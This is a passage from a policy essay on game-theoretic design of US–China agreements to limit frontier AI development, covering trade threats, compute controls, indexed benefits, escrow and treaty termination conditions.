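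The threat of lost trade lowers the payoff from breakout. If breaking out would cost the recipient 4 a year in trade, or 40 in all, a payoff of 100 falls to 60 and the benefit needed falls from 10 a year to 6. But like a fixed payment, the threat doesn't grow with the prize. If the prize doubles, the payoff rises to 210 even with the threat, and the recipient needs 21 a year, so the threat still saves the provider only 4 a year. It saves nothing if the recipient expects to lose the trade whatever it does.

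Trade threats against China also invite retaliation. When trade talks stalled in 2025, American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales to China, according to a Reuters report quoted by ChinaFile. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that concerns about retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open dealing.

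Restrictions on computing power would instead make a breakout less likely to succeed. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two policies.

| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent computing power from US cloud companies | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |

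The ranges for 2030 depend mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. If its production grows quickly, the American advantage will be threefold under the open policy and fivefold under the strict one. Washington would then have much less to threaten with than it does now.

Others object to the order of events. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States first pause to show it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the aim cannot be to make China accept American rules, and quotes President Xi's warning in July against "overstretching the national security concept". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China may not be racing towards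 superintelligence now, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. A public threat to China's trade could have that effect.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is doubtful about any such agreement. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but CFR does not see this as a template for harder agreements that would constrain China's development of AI.

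Salib's first claim is better supported than the second. A threat makes refusal worse for China without making second place more acceptable, and China can retaliate against the United States. A threat could work better against a smaller recipient that depends on American trade and never expected to lead.

### Indexes, reviews and fixed terms

The parties can tie a benefit to an index that updates it automatically, or negotiate a new one at regular reviews. At a review they can account for strategic changes that an index misses, but the benefit they agree on has to remain large enough until the next review. The table shows how large it must be at each review, as a multiple of what the recipient needs on that day. These multiples apply if growth in the breakout payoff always comes as a surprise and the recipient treats each new level as permanent.

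| Yearly growth in breakout payoff | Review every year | Review every 2 years | Review every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |

Governments sometimes miss deadlines. Members of the Paris climate agreement owed new reports on their emission targets in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had submitted them by September (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). If AI advances quickly, a review seven months late could come too late to save a bargain.

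A recipient whose benefits have fallen behind can get little help from international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removed an essential basis for their consent, and it radically transformed what they still have to do. Two governments that signed a deal because AI was advancing could hardly call further advances unforeseen. If the parties want to be able to renegotiate the benefits, they should include that right in the agreement.

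Reviews can also reward a recipient for becoming more threatening. Suppose each review sets the yearly benefit at a tenth of the recipient's own breakout payoff. By training engineers and collecting chips within the rules, the recipient can raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%. This raises its payoff from 100 to 130 and its yearly benefit from 10 to 13. An extra 3 a year, starting next year, is worth 27 today, so the recipient would spend up to 27 preparing for a breakout it did not intend to make. Some states may advance a nuclear programme for a similar reason, in the hope of a better deal.

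The agreement has to forbid these preparations, and inspectors have to be able to see them. Refusing to reward them with a larger benefit would not be enough, because once breakout is worth 130, a benefit of 10 a year no longer keeps the recipient in the agreement.

Fixed terms give the recipient no such incentive, but they can fail quickly. If the payoff starts at 100 and grows 20% a year without warning, a fixed benefit of 15 a year is enough for two years and too small in the third. A generous fixed benefit is probably safer for an agreement lasting a year or two. Over a longer period, the greater danger seems to be that the benefit will fall behind the payoff, because AI is advancing so fast.

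Benefits could be indexed to worldwide AI revenue to keep pace with ordinary growth, since one recipient can do little to change that revenue. Reviews could adjust the benefits for changes the index misses, such as a military breakthrough or a sharp fall in the cost of training. Reviewers could estimate what breakout would be worth to a typical state in the recipient's position, so that the recipient would gain less by improving its own breakout prospects.

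The provider's companies might still try to manipulate the index, for example by moving revenue into businesses it did not cover. Finke similarly warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the conditions for loosening limits on AI, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve.

### Payments held in escrow

Indexes and reviews determine how much the provider owes, but they cannot force it to deliver. In Justen's version of escrow, both sides leave deposits with a third party, and a side that defects loses its deposit, perhaps to its competitor. This gives the recipient more to lose from breakout and makes the provider's promises easier to believe.

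Escrow could save a cash deal that would otherwise fail because the recipient's threat is about to disappear. Suppose again that breakout is worth 100 this year or next year, and nothing after that. At the start of next year, the provider deposits 111 with a third party, which releases the money at the end of that year if the recipient has not broken out. The provider cannot take the money back once the threat has gone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recipient values the payment at about 100 at the start of the year, so it is willing to wait.

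The third party would have to judge whether a breakout had occurred and withstand pressure from a very powerful state. The deposit would also have to keep its value, and a fixed sum would fall behind as AI advanced. Shares in AI companies would do better, although a mutual pause could depress their price, and the provider might be able to freeze shares in companies subject to its laws.

Long delays also increase the payment needed. A payment five years away is worth 59% of its face value to a government with an annual discount factor of 0.9, but only 33% to one with a factor of 0.8. The second government would need a deposit about three times as large as an immediate payment for the deposit to be worth the same.

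### When an agreement should loosen or end

A planned end can greatly reduce the benefits an agreement must provide. Suppose a recipient promises to stay out for five years and may then build frontier AI openly, which will still be worth 100 to it. It needs benefits worth 10 a year to wait, with a total present value of 41, instead of 100 to stay out forever. But the agreement only delays the recipient. If the provider uses those years to get so far ahead that the recipient's freedom to build is worth only 40 at the end, the recipient will want about 19 a year.

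Finke examines how an agreement that limits every member could end. He assumes NATO members and China cap the computing power used to train any one model, much as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. That plan would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people could manage its risks. In Finke's terms, meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap, and meeting a termination condition ends the agreement.

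None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey lists conditions that would end it entirely. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke therefore graded several possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily members could verify them and how much sovereignty they preserve.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
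|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may still be dangerous when that date arrives. Developers who expect the limits to end then can spend the preceding years preparing to sprint, so the agreement may need stricter limits. A state or company that wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents to prevent the second condition from being met. A global project would require members to create an organisation that might become more powerful than some of them. If the project required one particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by refusing.

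Progress in safety rates highest for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to specify how much is enough. Finke's agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also started with research and left specific measures for later, but Finke would impose the limits on AI from the first day because AI develops much faster.

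Finke's plan does not pay states to comply, and since members cannot switch off each other's computers in this scenario, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A provider could add benefits, but if the breakout payoff grew 20% a year, a benefit fixed for five years would have to start at about two and a half times the amount needed at first. Relaxing the limits is also a benefit, because it lets a recipient gain some of the value of advanced AI without leaving. It is one of the few benefits that could grow with AI at little cost to the provider, though the extra computing power would also bring the recipient closer to a breakout.

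Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, in case a state outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before it opened. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every state capable of developing frontier AI had joined. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia, and governments still disagree about whether North Korea validly withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
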